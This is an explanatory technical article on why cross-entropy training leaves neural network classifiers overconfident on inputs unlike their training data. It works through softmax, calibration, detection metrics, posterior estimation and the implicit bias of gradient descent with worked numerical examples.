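# Why cross-entropy training makes classifiers confident on inputs unlike their training data

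## What does a classifier's confidence mean, and how is it judged on unfamiliar inputs?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat, dog or horse for a photograph, or spam or not spam for an email. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of correctly labeled examples. The usual measure of fit is the cross-entropy loss.

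A neural network classifier outputs a probability for each class, and people naturally treat the largest one as a measure of how much to trust the prediction. It is often a poor guide on inputs unlike the training examples. A network trained on handwritten digits still returns ten digit probabilities for a photograph of a shoe, and it may put most of the probability on a single digit. The loss, the length of training and the network's architecture could each contribute to this. We need a few definitions to separate their effects.

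### From logits to a loss

Take a network with only three classes, the digits 7, 1 and 4, and feed it a scan of a handwritten 7. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. Logits can be any numbers, negative ones included; suppose that here they are 4, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials:

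p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

where z_k is the logit of class k and K is the number of classes.

| Class | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Loss if this class is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 54.598 | 0.936 | 0.066 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.047 | 3.066 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.017 | 4.066 |

The exponentials add up to 58.316, and the confidence, which is the largest class probability, is 0.936. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 104, 101 and 100 give the same result, because the common factor cancels in the division. Raising the top logit from 4 to 5 increases the confidence to 0.976 and cuts the probability left for the other two classes by more than half. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute the frequency of high-confidence outputs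 partly to this fast growth of the exponential.

The cross-entropy loss on one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label, and the training loss is the average over all examples. The loss on the scan above is 0.066 if the correct label is 7 and 4.066 if it is 4.

Minimising this average is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, a much older statistical method. Suppose the training set has three examples and the network gives their correct labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. If the labels are independent given the inputs, the probability of obtaining all three, called the likelihood, is the product, 0.36. Minus its logarithm is 1.02, the sum of the three losses (0.105, 0.223 and 0.693). The logarithm turns products into sums and preserves order, so the weights with the lowest average loss also have the highest likelihood. This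 likelihood is the probability of the labels given the inputs; the network assigns no probability to the inputs themselves.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates the standard result that the expected loss is lowest if and only if the classifier outputs the posterior p(y|x), the true probability of each label given the input. If half of the scans that look a certain way are 7s and half are 1s, the best output for such a scan assigns a probability of one half to each digit.

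Softmax divides each logit's exponential by the sum of all K exponentials, so the K probabilities always add up to one and average 1/K. Confidence is the largest of these probabilities, so it cannot be lower than 1/K, which is 0.5 with two classes, 0.333 with three and 0.1 with ten. Networks can reach this minimum. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained some networks to be unconfident on noise images, and their average confidence on such images fell to 0.100 with ten classes and 0.010 with a hundred.

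Even at its lowest possible confidence, the classifier divides all the probability among the listed classes. One third each for 7, 1 and 4 means that the input is one of these three digits and that each is equally likely, which is false of a shoe. No choice of three logits expresses "none of these". To allow that answer, a designer has to add either a rule that rejects low-confidence answers or a separate output for abstention, and training has to reward that output on some inputs.

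### An ambiguous digit and a shoe

If the logits are 3, 3 and 0, the probabilities are 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024, so the confidence is 0.488. Such an output can be desirable in two different situations, which *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) illustrates with a digit classifier. An input halfway between a 1 and a 7 is uncertain because the two classes overlap, since people write both digits that way. The classifier should also be uncertain about a picture of clothing, because nothing in the training data helps classify it.

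Researchers call uncertainty from overlapping classes *aleatoric* (to do with chance) and uncertainty from lack of data or knowledge *epistemic*. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two questions. Someone asked whether a coin will land heads or tails should answer fifty-fifty. Someone who speaks no Swahili, asked whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", might also answer fifty-fifty, but a dictionary would settle that question, which is not possible for the coin toss. A single probability does not show which kind of uncertainty produced it.

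The usual rule that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty and leaves aleatoric uncertainty alone is a decent first approximation, but both halves have exceptions. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the learner has one measurement of each object and separate cleanly when it has two, so the "irreducible" part depends on what somebody chose to measure. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of data from the deployment distribution removes the uncertainty, but a single observation obtained by a different route removes all of it. The shoe is arguably a similar case, since a million more digits would teach the network nothing about shoes, while a few labelled shoes would help a good deal.

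In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot express all the distinctions researchers use them for. They find that each term is used for several distinct mathematical quantities, some describing a model's beliefs and others describing the process that generated the data. The plain descriptions *overlapping classes* and *lack of data* are less ambiguous and are sufficient here.

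### A new style or a new class

An in-distribution input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution input comes from a different one. Out-of-distribution inputs include two cases that require opposite answers.

A classifier trained on pen-and-paper digits should still confidently answer "7" when shown a 7 chalked on a brick wall, even though the image may look like nothing in its training set. This is an example of *covariate shift*, which *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs while p(y|x) stays fixed. If the classifier is shown a shoe, none of its possible answers is right. This is *semantic shift*, which the same paper defines as the test labels having no member in common with the training labels. In the driving examples from *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), familiar categories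 at night are covariate shift, and a bicycle is semantic shift if "bicycle" was not among the training categories.

What counts as success depends on whether a test contains covariate shift or semantic shift. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) treats covariate shift mostly as a test of whether a model still gets the answer right, and semantic shift as the case where it should make no prediction. Similarly, the benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) has a setting where pictures of known classes in a changed style count as in-distribution, so a detector that rejects them scores lower. But the survey also describes tasks such as industrial inspection, where a detector should reject inputs because their surface appearance has changed.

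The two shifts are also hard to separate in practice. Images of new classes tend to differ in style too, so a detector may do well on a test of new classes by responding to style. ImageNet-OOD uses images chosen to keep the differences in style small.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. In Guo and colleagues' example, 80 of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8 should be correct, and the same match should hold at every other confidence level. The common summary figure is the expected calibration error, which is computed by grouping predictions into bands of confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each band. If 60 predictions at 0.9 include 48 correct ones (a gap of 0.1) and 40 predictions at 0.6 include 24 (no gap), the error is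 0.06.

Calibration is measured on a particular population of inputs, and a classifier that is calibrated on one may not be calibrated on another. The measure is still meaningful when familiar classes appear in a new style. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier comparison in which accuracy and calibration both got worse as the inputs shifted. Calibration has almost no meaning for inputs that belong to none of the known classes, because accuracy is zero and all of the confidence is excess. A ten-class softmax always gives its top class a probability of at least 0.1, so the gap between confidence and accuracy on these inputs cannot fall below 0.1, however well the classifier is trained.

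A classifier can be calibrated without its confidence being informative. If the ten digits are equally common, a program that outputs 0.1 for every class on every input is perfectly calibrated on digits, but its outputs are useless for telling one digit from another.

### Level and ranking

The simplest description of a classifier's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is the mean maximum confidence, which is its average confidence over a set of them. This measures how high the confidence is, but not whether familiar inputs get higher confidence than unfamiliar ones. If they do, a threshold can separate the two, whatever the overall level, by accepting inputs whose confidence is at least some value and rejecting the rest.

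Researchers often use two measures of how well a score ranks in-distribution inputs above out-of-distribution ones. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random out-of-distribution one. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation, and it doesn't depend on a particular threshold. FPR95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the share of out-of-distribution inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better.

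Suppose a digit classifier receives 20 digits and 10 shoes and returns these confidences:

| Input | Confidences | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 20 digits | 16 at 0.99, 3 at 0.97, 1 at 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 10 shoes | 1 at 0.98, 4 at 0.95, 5 at 0.80 | 0.878 |

The classifier is badly overconfident on the shoes. It assigns them to digit classes at an average confidence of 0.878 and is wrong every time. But it still ranks digits above shoes well. The AUROC is the fraction of the 200 digit-shoe pairs in which the digit gets the higher confidence. Each of the 16 digits at 0.99 outscores all ten shoes (160 pairs), each of the three at 0.97 outscores nine (27 pairs), and the one at 0.85 outscores five, so the AUROC is 192/200, or 0.96. A threshold of 0.97 accepts 19 of the 20 digits and one of the ten shoes, so FPR95 is 10%.

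Subtracting 0.4 from all thirty confidences lowers the shoes' average to 0.478. The AUROC and FPR95 stay the same, because the order doesn't change and the threshold drops to 0.57. Changing only the level of the confidences therefore doesn't improve detection, but it greatly helps a user who takes them at face value.

This happens with real classifiers. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed handwritten characters from other alphabets to a digit classifier and found a mean confidence of 86% with an AUROC of 96%. A classifier can also be less confident than another on unfamiliar inputs and still rank them worse. In experiments by Hein and colleagues, a network trained on photographs of house numbers had a mean confidence of 0.722 on pictures of classrooms, with an AUROC of 0.945. A network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, had a lower mean confidence on the classrooms,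 0.592, but also a much lower AUROC, 0.690. It was less confident on its own test images too (0.751, against 0.980 for the house-number network), so the gap in confidence between its test images and the classrooms was smaller.

Even the two ranking measures can conflict. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, report a CIFAR-100 network whose confidence separated photographs from random noise with an AUROC of 0.843 and an FPR95 of 99.2%. Most photographs scored above the noise, but some scored so low that a threshold accepting 95% of the photographs also accepted nearly all the noise.

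Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but this matters to a user. If the classifier in the worked example receives 1,000 digits and 10 shoes, with the same rejection rates as before, the threshold rejects 50 digits and 9 shoes, so 50 of the 59 rejections are false alarms.

Ranking by confidence can also confuse ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones. A threshold on confidence rejects the scan halfway between 1 and 7 along with the shoe, or accepts both. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) measured this effect by comparing familiar images that fit several labels with images of new classes. Scores computed from the logits separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

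## What does cross-entropy ask for on inputs that training never contains?

A network trained only on images of digits never incurs a loss on an image of a shoe. We can see what follows by writing the loss as an average over all possible inputs and looking at each input's contribution.

### The best output at a single input

Let p(x) be the probability with which the training distribution produces the input x (a density, if inputs are continuous), and let q(y|x) be the probability the classifier gives to label y. The expected cross-entropy loss is

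L(q) = Σ_x p(x) × [ −Σ_y p(y|x) log q(y|x) ]

The bracket is the average loss at x over its possible labels, and p(x) is the weight of that input in the total. If the classifier is flexible enough to set its output at each input independently, minimizing each bracket separately minimizes the total.

Suppose that 70% of the scans with a certain shape are 7s and the other 30% are 1s.

| Probability given to 7 | Average loss on such scans |
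|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

The loss is lowest at 0.70, the true frequency. The general proof splits the bracket into two sums:

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The first sum is the entropy of the labels at x, which doesn't depend on the classifier. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior to the classifier's output. Because log t is at most t − 1, Σ p log(q/p) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 0. The divergence is the negative of Σ p log(q/p), so it is never negative, and it is zero only when q = p. In the table the entropy is 0.611, and an output of 0.90 adds a divergence of 0.154.

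Richard and Lippmann (1991) gave simple proofs of this result for squared error and cross-entropy in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*. Xie (2025) works through the case of softmax outputs in *How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network trained on classification?*

Cross-entropy penalises overconfidence on inputs whose labels are mixed. But most images in an ordinary training set have one clear label, so the posterior probability of that label is close to 1, and the output that minimises the loss is also close to 1.

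### Where the data density is zero

If p(x) is zero, the bracket at x has zero weight, whatever the classifier outputs there. Two classifiers can agree on every possible digit and still differ on a shoe, where the first gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 and the second gives "7" a probability of 0.999. They have the same training loss, loss on new digits and expected loss, so neither more digits nor a better optimiser can favour the first over the second.

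Rare inputs do affect the average loss, but very little. If one digit in a million is written in a strange style, cutting the loss on that style from 3 to 0.1 lowers the average by 0.0000029. Cutting the loss on every ordinary digit by 0.00001 lowers the average more than three times as much.

Cross-entropy rewards confidence on every training example with a predictable label, but it neither rewards nor penalises confidence on inputs outside the training data. This is a narrower claim than people often make. If two networks assign the same probabilities on the training data, they have the same loss, even if one is confident about shoes and the other is not.

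Posterior estimation alone doesn't imply lower confidence on out-of-distribution inputs, because the estimate carries no weight in the loss where there are no data. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) nevertheless infer lower confidence from the same theorem, reasoning that networks estimate posteriors, in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, which presents a defence against images that an attacker has altered to mislead a classifier. Their networks may well be less confident on out-of-distribution inputs, and their experiments support this for the inputs they used.

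The training loss is an average over a finite list of images, so it puts no condition on the output for a shoe, or even for a new digit. Networks still classify new digits well because their architecture and the way training adjusts their weights extend what they learned to similar inputs. Those same influences determine the output for a shoe, and they can lower confidence as well as raise it. Pearce and colleagues found that trained image classifiers often give unfamiliar images lower confidence, which needs an explanation but is consistent with the loss putting no condition on those images.

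Training a network to report its own uncertainty does not seem to supply the missing incentive. A *second-order* predictor outputs a distribution over possible probabilities: a narrow one around 0.5 for a coin known to be fair, and a wide one for a coin about which nothing is known. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) found that minimising the losses it examined encourages such a predictor to state more or less confidence than it should, and that the stated uncertainty fails to shrink as the sample grows. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) generalised the finding in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. No loss seems to make honest reports of ignorance the best policy, in the way that cross-entropy does for ordinary probabilities. This may be because a label records only how the coin landed and carries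 no information about how much evidence the learner had.

### Exact posteriors far from the data

A network that matched the posterior perfectly could still be very confident where data are almost absent. Suppose the input is a single number, and the two classes are equally common and follow normal (Gaussian) distributions with variance 1, centred at −1 and +1. By Bayes' rule, the posterior for the second class depends only on the ratio of the two class densities at x. The logarithm of that ratio is

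(x + 1)²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = 2x

so the posterior for the second class is sigmoid(2x), that is, 1/(1 + exp(−2x)). It is 0.88 at x = 1, the centre of the second class, and 0.99995 at x = 5. Fewer than two inputs in 100,000 lie beyond 5, so a training set of 10,000 examples would most likely contain none.

If the two classes really are Gaussian, this confidence is correct, because an input at 5 belongs to the second class in all but about one case in 22,000. Both densities are tiny there, but the first class's is far smaller, and the posterior depends only on their ratio.

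The result depends heavily on the shape of the tails. Replace the Gaussians with Cauchy distributions, which have the same centres and a similar hump but much heavier tails. The density of a Cauchy class centred at m is proportional to 1/(1 + (x − m)²), and the posterior for the second class becomes

1/2 + x/(x² + 2)

This reaches its maximum of 0.854 at about x = 1.41 and then returns towards one half.

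| x | Gaussian: density of inputs | Gaussian: posterior | Cauchy: density of inputs | Cauchy: posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.242 | 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.226 | 0.881 | 0.191 | 0.833 |
| 5 | 0.000067 | 0.99995 | 0.014 | 0.685 |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.999999998 | 0.003 | 0.598 |

Far from both centres, the two Cauchy densities fall at nearly the same rate and their ratio approaches 1. So the correct prediction that far out can be nearly certain or almost completely uncertain, depending on how quickly each class's density falls. That rate is hardest to estimate from a sample, because so few points lie in the tails. A classifier fitted to the Gaussian sample is extrapolating at x = 10, and the true distribution could be different there and still have produced the same data.

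### How close trained networks come to a known posterior

These results describe the best possible classifier, which a trained network only approximates. Nobody knows the true posterior for photographs, so researchers test the approximation on artificial data.

Xie trained small networks on single numbers drawn from two Gaussian classes, in three settings of increasing difficulty. In the easiest setting, both classes had a standard deviation of 1 and their centres were 3 apart. After 100 training batches, the network's output was nearly identical to the true posterior.

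In the other two settings the first class had a standard deviation of 2, so its tails extend beyond those of the second class on both sides. The posterior probability is therefore higher for the wide class at both ends and for the narrow class in between. With the narrow class centred at 1, the network matched this shape reasonably well after 1,000 batches. With the narrow class centred at 3, the network fit the left-hand crossing between the classes after 1,000 batches but fit the right-hand one poorly, and its output was still clearly wrong after 10,000.

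Xie suggests that the cause is sparse data on the right, and the share of examples beyond the right-hand crossing supports this. In the second setting, the crossing is at about 2.8, and one example in 18 lies beyond it. In the third, it is at about 6.4, and one example in 2,000 lies beyond it. The shape to be learned is almost the same in both settings, but in the third, errors past the crossing have about a hundredth as much weight in the loss.

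Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on realistic images in *Beyond the Loss Curve*. They trained one normalizing flow per class on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. A normalizing flow is a generative network that can compute the exact density it assigns to an image. The researchers treated the flows as the true data distribution, so they could generate labelled images and use Bayes' rule to compute the exact posterior for each. They then trained ordinary classifiers on these images and measured the average KL divergence between the posterior and the classifiers' predictions. They compared ResNet-18, a convolutional network, with ViT-B-16, a vision transformer without pretraining. The figures are in nats, the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms.

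| Network | 100 images | 1,000 images | 5,000 images | 10,000 images | 40,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (ResNet-18) | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| Transformer (ViT-B-16) | 0.131 | 0.141 | 0.099 | 0.117 | 0.117 |

The convolutional network closed most of the gap, while the transformer closed hardly any of it. This difference was barely visible in their accuracy. After training on 50,000 images, the convolutional network classified 97.7% of images correctly and the transformer 97.0%, against a theoretical best of 99.8%.

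The entropy of the labels in this world, which is the loss no network can avoid, is only 0.012 nats. Even the better network, trained on 40,000 images, had about twice that much avoidable loss. Khorasani and colleagues write that the unavoidable part dominates the total for large training sets, which doesn't fit these figures. They caution that their world is synthetic and has three classes, and that the comparison of architectures may depend on training settings.

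The KL divergence in this test is an average weighted by p(x), like the loss. A score of zero would mean a perfect match on images that the flows generate, but it would not constrain the output on any other input. A separate experiment suggests that little may carry over to other inputs. Adding moderate random noise to the images lowered accuracy from about 97% to about 77%.

Richard and Lippmann had already noted that the accuracy of the estimates depends on the complexity of the network, the amount of training data, and how well those data reflect the true distributions and class frequencies. By definition, the training data don't reflect the distribution that an out-of-distribution input comes from.

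### The missing input density

The probability of seeing an input x together with its label y is p(x) × p(y|x). A cross-entropy classifier models only p(y|x), while p(x) measures how familiar the input is.

The example of the two Gaussian classes shows why the second factor cannot substitute for the first. Suppose another population has inputs spread evenly from −10 to 10 and labels that follow the same rule, so that an input at x belongs to the second class with probability sigmoid(2x). Both populations have the same posterior and therefore the same ideal classifier, which outputs 0.99995 at x = 5. That input is rare in the first population but as common as any other in the second, and we cannot tell which is the case from the classifier's output.

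An obvious remedy is to estimate p(x) separately and distrust the classifier wherever the estimate is low. An older paper, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, proposed a numerical measure of an input's novelty as a guide to the reliability of networks in industrial use. Pearce and colleagues fitted a density estimate to the activations in a network's last hidden layer, where the training examples of each class form a cluster. They show that an unfamiliar input gets low softmax confidence only if it lands near a boundary between two classes, but gets low density anywhere outside the clusters. An input far out on the "cat" side of the boundary therefore gets high confidence and low density.

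But density is also a flawed test for unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* points out that the relevant quantity is the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x), where p(x|OOD) is the density of the unfamiliar inputs, and p(x) alone doesn't determine it. Suppose familiar inputs are Gaussian around 0 and unfamiliar ones Gaussian around 2, both with variance 1. Ranking inputs by their true density under the familiar distribution gives an AUROC of 0.855. Ranking them from left to right, as a Gaussian centred infinitely far to the left would, gives 0.921, even though that Gaussian describes the data very badly. The true density does worse because it treats inputs at −2 and +2 as equally unfamiliar, while nearly all the unfamiliar inputs are on the right.

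The same thing happened with real features when the researchers deliberately worsened the fit of a density model of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with a thousand classes. The model steadily got better at detecting unfamiliar images. Low density is the ideal criterion only if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the space where density is measured. Even then, the choice of space matters, because stretching or squeezing the coordinates changes p(x) but not the ratio. So p(x) contains information that a classifier lacks, but using it to detect unfamiliar inputs requires an assumption about what those inputs look like.

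### The closed label set

In the Gaussian example, one of the two labels was always right. But a cat-or-dog classifier has no correct output for a truck, just as the digit classifier has none for a shoe. Trucks have zero density under both classes, so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero and the posterior is undefined. The classifier still returns two probabilities, which are best read as how likely cat and dog each are if the image shows one of them.

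Computing the posterior exactly wouldn't prevent confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The flows in Khorasani and colleagues' experiment assign some positive density to any image, so Bayes' rule would give probabilities of "cat", "dog" and "wild animal" even for a picture of a truck. If one flow's density for that picture were a thousand times the other two combined, the exact posterior for that flow's class would be 0.999.

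Training on a fixed set of classes also limits which features a network learns. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* observes that a classifier trained only to separate cars from trucks has no reason to learn what distinguishes a dog from either. It may confidently label a dog a truck if the picture contains features like those that separate trucks from cars. The researchers trained a network on small photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. In the network's last hidden layer, the dogs overlapped heavily with the cats, because the training set contained no dogs and learning to tell the two apart would not have lowered the training loss. A detector that measured distance from the training clusters reached an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than chance.

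Larger and more varied training reduces this loss of information but doesn't remove it. The researchers also trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar images and images from new classes. This gave it an advantage over a real detector, which has no examples of the new classes. Even with features from a very large vision model pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set of new classes was more than five percentage points short of perfect. They call this gap irreducible, which is a little strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate some of those images. But the best of the standard detection methods they tried did consistently worse than the linear classifier.

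## Why does training go on raising confidence after the answers are right?

The network already classifies the scan of a 7 correctly, with logits of 4, 1 and 0 and a confidence of 0.936. Further training on that scan still raises the confidence, because the loss is 0.066 and can fall only if the probability of "7" rises. The same weights also produce the network's output for a shoe, so training after the network has fitted its digits can also change its output for unfamiliar inputs.

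### The gradient on a correct answer

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient gives that direction, along with how quickly the loss changes. If y is the correct class, the loss on one example is

−log p_y = −z_y + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit z_k is the predicted probability minus the target, which is p_k − 1 for the correct class and p_k for every other class. For the scan, the three derivatives are −0.064, 0.047 and 0.017. If we could adjust the logits directly, one gradient descent step of size 1 would move them from 4, 1 and 0 to 4.064, 0.953 and −0.017, and raise the confidence from 0.936 to 0.942. The next step would be slightly smaller, but no step would be zero, because softmax gives a probability of exactly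 1 only if the logits are infinitely far apart.

With two classes, the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), where the margin m is the correct logit minus the other one. Margins of 2, 4 and 8 give losses of 0.127, 0.018 and 0.0003. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles every logit, and so every margin. If a classifier already gets all its training examples right, this always lowers its training loss without changing any of its answers.

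### When some labels are wrong

Doubling the logits is costly if some training labels disagree with the classifier. Suppose that someone flips 10% of the labels at random in a two-class problem, and that the classifier gives the originally correct class the same margin m on every example. The average loss is then

0.9 × log(1 + exp(−m)) + 0.1 × log(1 + exp(m))

| Margin | Confidence | Loss, unflipped label | Loss, flipped label | Average loss |
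|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.327 |
| ln 9 ≈ 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.418 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 8.0003 | 0.800 |

The confidence that minimizes the average loss is again the true label frequency, here 0.9, so the best margin is ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9. At larger margins, the loss on the flipped examples grows almost in proportion to the margin, while the loss on the remaining 90% is already small and can fall only slightly.

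The weights can grow without limit if the training data are separable, meaning that the model can classify every example correctly, and sometimes even if they aren't. Suppose that a spam filter can't avoid some errors, but one rare word appears in only ten training emails, all of them spam. Raising that word's weight lowers the loss on those ten emails and doesn't affect the others, so the weight grows without limit. Kallel, Tölle and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce*, prove that a linear classifier's best weights are finite if scaling up the weights in any direction makes some examples wrong by a growing amount, which is a stricter condition than non-separability.

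A large network can also exceed the ln 9 limit. The calculation assumes that the classifier treats flipped and unflipped examples alike, but no two photographs are identical, and a network with enough weights can learn each wrong label individually, which makes its training data separable again. Kallel and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using human annotators' labels, about 9% of which were wrong. The networks trained with cross-entropy were well calibrated only early in training, and their calibration then got worse as their confidence kept rising. We would expect this if they were memorising the wrong labels, although the calibration curves alone don't prove it.

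### Where the weights go

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) works out what happens if training on separable data never stops. Its main result is about a linear classifier with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. The classifier has a weight vector w and no constant term, so its logit for an input x is w·x. Its margin is y(w·x).

After t steps of gradient descent with a small enough step size, the weights are

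w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector for which y(ŵ·x) is at least 1 on every training example. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets, and in the exceptional ones it grows no faster than log log t. The distance from an example to the decision boundary is its margin divided by the length of the weight vector, so the shortest such vector puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This is the maximum-margin direction, the same one that a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) finds by solving for it explicitly.

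The first step of the proof is to show that the weights can't converge to a finite value. Separability means that some vector w* classifies every example correctly. At any finite w, adding a small multiple of w* lowers the loss on every example, so the gradient isn't zero. But gradient descent with small steps on a smooth loss drives the gradient towards zero, which is possible only if every margin goes to infinity.

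The direction of the weight vector follows from the shape of the loss. An example with a large margin m contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to exp(−m). If two examples have margins of 3 and 5, the first contributes about 7 times as much as the second. Once the weights have doubled, the margins are 6 and 10 and the ratio is about 55. Eventually, almost all of the gradient comes from the examples nearest the boundary, so the weight vector becomes a combination of those examples, which is the mathematical condition for a maximum margin.

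The same exponential makes the margin grow logarithmically. For a single example with x = 1, the margin m grows at a rate of exp(−m). After t steps, m = log t fits this rule, because its growth rate and exp(−log t) both equal 1/t. The margin therefore grows more and more slowly but never stops growing, and it doubles between step 100 and step 10,000.

The maximum-margin direction is specific to gradient descent. In one of the paper's experiments, Adam, another popular optimiser, also classified all the training data correctly but ended up with a different boundary. But any method that drives cross-entropy towards zero on separable data has to make the margins grow without limit.

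### What this does to an input outside the training set

The logit of an unseen input x is (ŵ·x) log t plus the bounded contribution of ρ(t). If we ignore that contribution and write s for ŵ·x, then the probability of the positive class is

t^s / (1 + t^s)

The training examples nearest the boundary have s equal to 1 or −1. An unseen input can have any value.

| s = ŵ·x | Confidence at t = 100 | Confidence at t = 10,000 |
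|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.613 | 0.715 |
| 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.9999 |

Confidence on an input with s = 1 rises from 99% to 99.99%, even if that input never appears in training. Confidence on an input half as far from the boundary as the closest training example still reaches 99%. Logits grow for every input except those exactly on the maximum-margin boundary, where s = 0.

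Inputs on which training doesn't raise confidence aren't always rare. Each step of gradient descent changes the weight vector w by a combination of training inputs, so an input whose dot product with every training input is zero keeps the logit it had before training. For example, if the corner pixels are zero in every training digit, training never raises the classifier's confidence on a picture with light only in the corners. Training raises confidence on unfamiliar inputs through the features they share with the training data.

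In this two-class setting, growth raises confidence without changing how inputs rank by confidence. Once the direction has settled, an input with s = 0.5 has lower confidence than one with s = 1 after both 100 and 10,000 training steps. AUROC therefore stays the same while mean maximum confidence rises.

Soudry and colleagues prove the same result for cross-entropy with more than two classes. For almost all separable data sets, each class's weight vector grows in proportion to log t, apart from a bounded remainder.

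### A network trained for 4,000 epochs

The theory also predicts that the loss on new examples from the training distribution will rise. If the maximum-margin classifier gets such an example wrong, say with y(ŵ·x) = −0.5, the loss on that example is about 2.4 at 100 steps and 4.6 at 10,000. A single such error in a validation set (labelled examples held out from training) makes the validation loss grow like log t, even if accuracy is improving.

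Soudry and colleagues checked this by training a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a constant learning rate and no weight decay (a penalty on large weights). An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the weight norm is the length of the last layer's weight vector.

| Epoch | Weight norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
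| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The norm roughly doubled while the number of epochs increased 80-fold. Each doubling of the epochs added about 2.2 to the norm on average, so its growth was uneven but close to logarithmic. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, the network made no training errors and its validation error barely changed, but the norm and the validation loss both kept rising.

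The network became far more confident in its remaining mistakes. If those mistakes account for nearly all of the validation loss, the average loss per mistake rose from about 4 to about 13, which means the probability of the correct class on a typical misclassified photograph fell from around 1.5% to around two in a million. This is one run of one network, and it tests the growth in scale but not the effect of that growth on unfamiliar inputs, because the validation photographs come from the same distribution as the training data.

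Guo and colleagues had already used a similar argument to explain why newer networks were less well calibrated than older ones. A 2005 study had found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems, but by 2017 the networks in common use no longer were. On CIFAR-100, the average confidence of a five-layer network of a 1998 design closely matched its accuracy, while that of a 110-layer ResNet was well above it. Calibration error also rose as they made networks deeper or wider. They argued that a larger network can fit almost all of its training examples, after which it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident, though they stopped short of claiming that size causes miscalibration. As in the CIFAR-10 run, accuracy improved while loss got worse, with test error falling from 29% to 27% as test loss rose.

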